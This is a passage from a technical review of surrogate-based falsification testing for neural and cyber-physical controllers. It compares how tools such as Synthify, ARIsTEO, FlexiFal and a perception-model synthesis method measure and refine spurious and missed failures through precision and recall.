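Consider a controller that fails from 40 of 1,000 possible starts. Surrogate A fails from 12 starts, of which 10 are genuine failures of the controller. Surrogate B fails from 60, of which 38 are genuine. Two standard measures describe the difference:

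precision = genuine failures found / all failures with the surrogate

recall = genuine failures found / all failures with the controller

| Surrogate | Genuine failures found | Spurious failures | Missed failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 30 | 83% | 25% |
| B | 38 | 22 | 2 | 63% | 95% |
| Never fails | 0 | 0 | 40 | undefined | 0% |

A count of spurious failures leaves out the controller's failures that the surrogate misses. By this count, A is much better than B and a surrogate that never fails is perfect, even though A misses three quarters of the controller's failures and B misses only two. Counting the starts where the surrogate and the controller get the same verdict doesn't help much either. The rate is 96.8% for A, 97.6% for B and 96% for the surrogate that never fails. All three are high because the controller passes from most starts.

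B finds enough genuine failures to easily justify checking its spurious ones. Checking every failure takes 12 runs of the controller for A and 60 for B. The extra 48 runs reveal 28 more genuine failures, or one for every 1.7 runs. Random testing without a surrogate would need 25 runs per failure on average.

The standard replay procedure can measure precision but not recall, because it runs the controller only from starts where the surrogate fails. To estimate recall, the tester must also run the controller from some of the starts where the surrogate passes. Surrogate A passes from 988 starts, and the controller fails from 30 of these. If the tester picks 100 of the 988 at random, about three will lead to a failure. Scaling up to all 988 gives an estimate of about 30 missed failures and a recall of 25%, which match the true values. But with only three failures in 100 runs, the 95% confidence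 interval for recall is wide, from about 11% to about 60%.

Estimating recall takes even more controller runs when the surrogate is good. Surrogate B passes from 940 starts and misses only two failures, so a random sample of 100 of those starts would contain neither failure about 80% of the time. But finding no failures in 100 runs is still compatible with up to 26 missed failures, or a recall of 59%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the tester would need about 420 controller runs from the 940 starts with no failures, and these are runs the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

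Testers can avoid some of this effort by concentrating on starts where the surrogate only narrowly passes. Jodat and colleagues describe methods in which a surrogate predicts each test's score without running the system. The tester accepts a predicted verdict only if the surrogate's typical error would not change it. Otherwise, the tester runs the real system and uses the result to improve the surrogate. This rule also applies to predicted passes, so it can uncover missed failures. It still overlooks failures where the surrogate predicts a pass by more than its typical error.

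Jodat and colleagues used the test results to learn simple rules that predict which inputs cause failures. With their best method, the rules had an average precision of 72% and a recall of 88%, so 28% of the predicted failures were wrong and the rules missed 12% of the real ones. A count of spurious failures would have included the wrong predictions but not the missed failures.

Shi and colleagues don't report recall, but their coverage results hint at missed failures. In the main experiment, Synthify broke 76.4% of the 4-Car Platoon's 14 limits on average, or about 11 of them. In a separate experiment with the same search settings, it broke all 14. The system can therefore break every limit, and a typical run in the main experiment missed about three. The count of spurious failures for this system was nevertheless zero. The program may not have reproduced the missing failures, or the search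 may not have reached them in 50 trials. Running both the neural controller and the program from the starts that broke those limits in the other experiment would show which explanation is right.

### How other methods use spurious failures

Synthify's refinement follows an idea from formal verification called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A verifier analyses a simplified version of a system, checks any failure it finds against the original, and makes the simplified version more detailed if the failure is spurious. In the classic method, the simplified version allows everything the original can do and possibly more, so it can produce spurious failures but can't miss real ones. Proving it safe therefore also proves the original safe. A surrogate that only approximates the original's outputs doesn't guarantee this.

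Several other methods apply the idea to surrogates that model the whole system, including the plant, instead of only the controller. Their spurious failures can come from errors in modelling either the physics or the controller. Synthify runs its search with the original plant simulation, so any difference in the verdict must come from the surrogate program. Counts from the two kinds of surrogate are therefore not directly comparable.

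*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool for testing systems that take a long time to simulate. Simulating 24 hours of a satellite's operation, for example, took about 84 minutes. ARIsTEO fits a surrogate to some of the original's recorded inputs and outputs, searches the surrogate for an input that makes it fail, and runs that input on the original. If the original does not fail, the failure was spurious, and ARIsTEO retrains the surrogate with the new recording and searches again.

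On five public models, ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations than S-TaLiRo, the MATLAB tool on which PSY-TaLiRo is based, and took 31.3% less time to find them. On a large satellite model, it needed four hours per violation on average, whereas S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. If each simulation took 84 minutes there too, four hours allowed fewer than three runs of the original, so ARIsTEO can't have had to check many spurious failures for each genuine one. Because ARIsTEO retrains its surrogate, as Synthify does, this reflects the whole procedure more than the fidelity of the first surrogate.

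In FlexiFal's network-based search, Kundu and colleagues handle a spurious failure differently, by removing the failing input from the search and leaving the network unchanged. This avoids retraining, which would be slow because some of their networks took about four hours to train. All the spurious failures also come from the same surrogate, so the count is easier to interpret than Synthify's. But removing one input doesn't correct the surrogate's error, and the search may next find an almost identical input with the same problem. The reported counts also leave out runs that never found a genuine failure, and some of those may have had the most spurious ones. The network-based search succeeded on only 14 of 37 test problems.

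FlexiFal's other surrogate, a decision tree, succeeded on 33 of the 37. It predicts the robustness value of a run from its starting state and inputs. The search looks for branches of the tree where the predicted value is negative, then runs the real system from random points in the corresponding regions. If this doesn't produce enough failures, Kundu and colleagues add the new runs to the training data and fit the tree again.

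Checking a whole region shows roughly how often the tree's predictions are right there. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, Kundu and colleagues needed 400 simulations to find one failure and 500 in total to find 50. The last hundred runs produced about 49 failures, which suggests a precision of roughly one half in the regions the search had reached by then.

The tree can also reveal missed failures. If it predicts no negative values, the search tests the region where the predicted value is closest to zero. The real system may fail there even though the tree predicts it will pass. Synthify's search has no equivalent step.

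In the optimal-control method, the surrogate is a formula. A neural network first learns how the system's state changes over time, and a second algorithm looks for a formula that reproduces the network's predictions. An optimiser then calculates the inputs that should make the formula violate the specification most severely. If the real system doesn't fail with these inputs, the method adds the run to its data and trains a new network from scratch, so that the earliest recordings don't influence the result too much. Synthify, by contrast, makes only a small change to the existing program.

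The test system was a magnet that a neural controller keeps floating at a set height. Each search could use at most ten experiments on the real system, itself a simulation. For two specifications, all ten repeats of the search found a failure, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 experiments. For the third, six of the ten repeats found one, after an average of 4.8 experiments.

Extra experiments were usually needed because the optimiser had stopped without reaching a solution, so they can't simply be counted as spurious failures. Sometimes the inputs from an unfinished calculation made the real system fail anyway. The researchers added these "fluke" failures to the training data but didn't count them as successes, because the method had not found them as intended. The six successes in ten therefore measure how reliably the whole method works and can't be converted into a precision for the surrogate.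 The number of searches that came across a real failure may be higher than six.

In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), Ghosh, Pant and colleagues refine their surrogate with missed failures instead of spurious ones. The surrogate replaces a car's perception module, which estimates the car's position or surroundings from sensor data. For each situation, it gives a range of estimates meant to cover what the real module might produce, including its mistakes. The researchers design a controller that is safe with every estimate in the range, then search for failures with the real module in the loop.

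Any failure Ghosh and colleagues find is one that the surrogate missed, because the controller had appeared safe with the surrogate. They use the failed runs to correct the surrogate's ranges, design a new controller and search again, until they find no more failures in a fixed number of attempts. They don't guarantee that the final ranges include every possible mistake, but their method corrects the kind of error that Synthify can't detect. Every search has to run the real perception module, so this approach would save a tester little time if the slow part were a neural controller.
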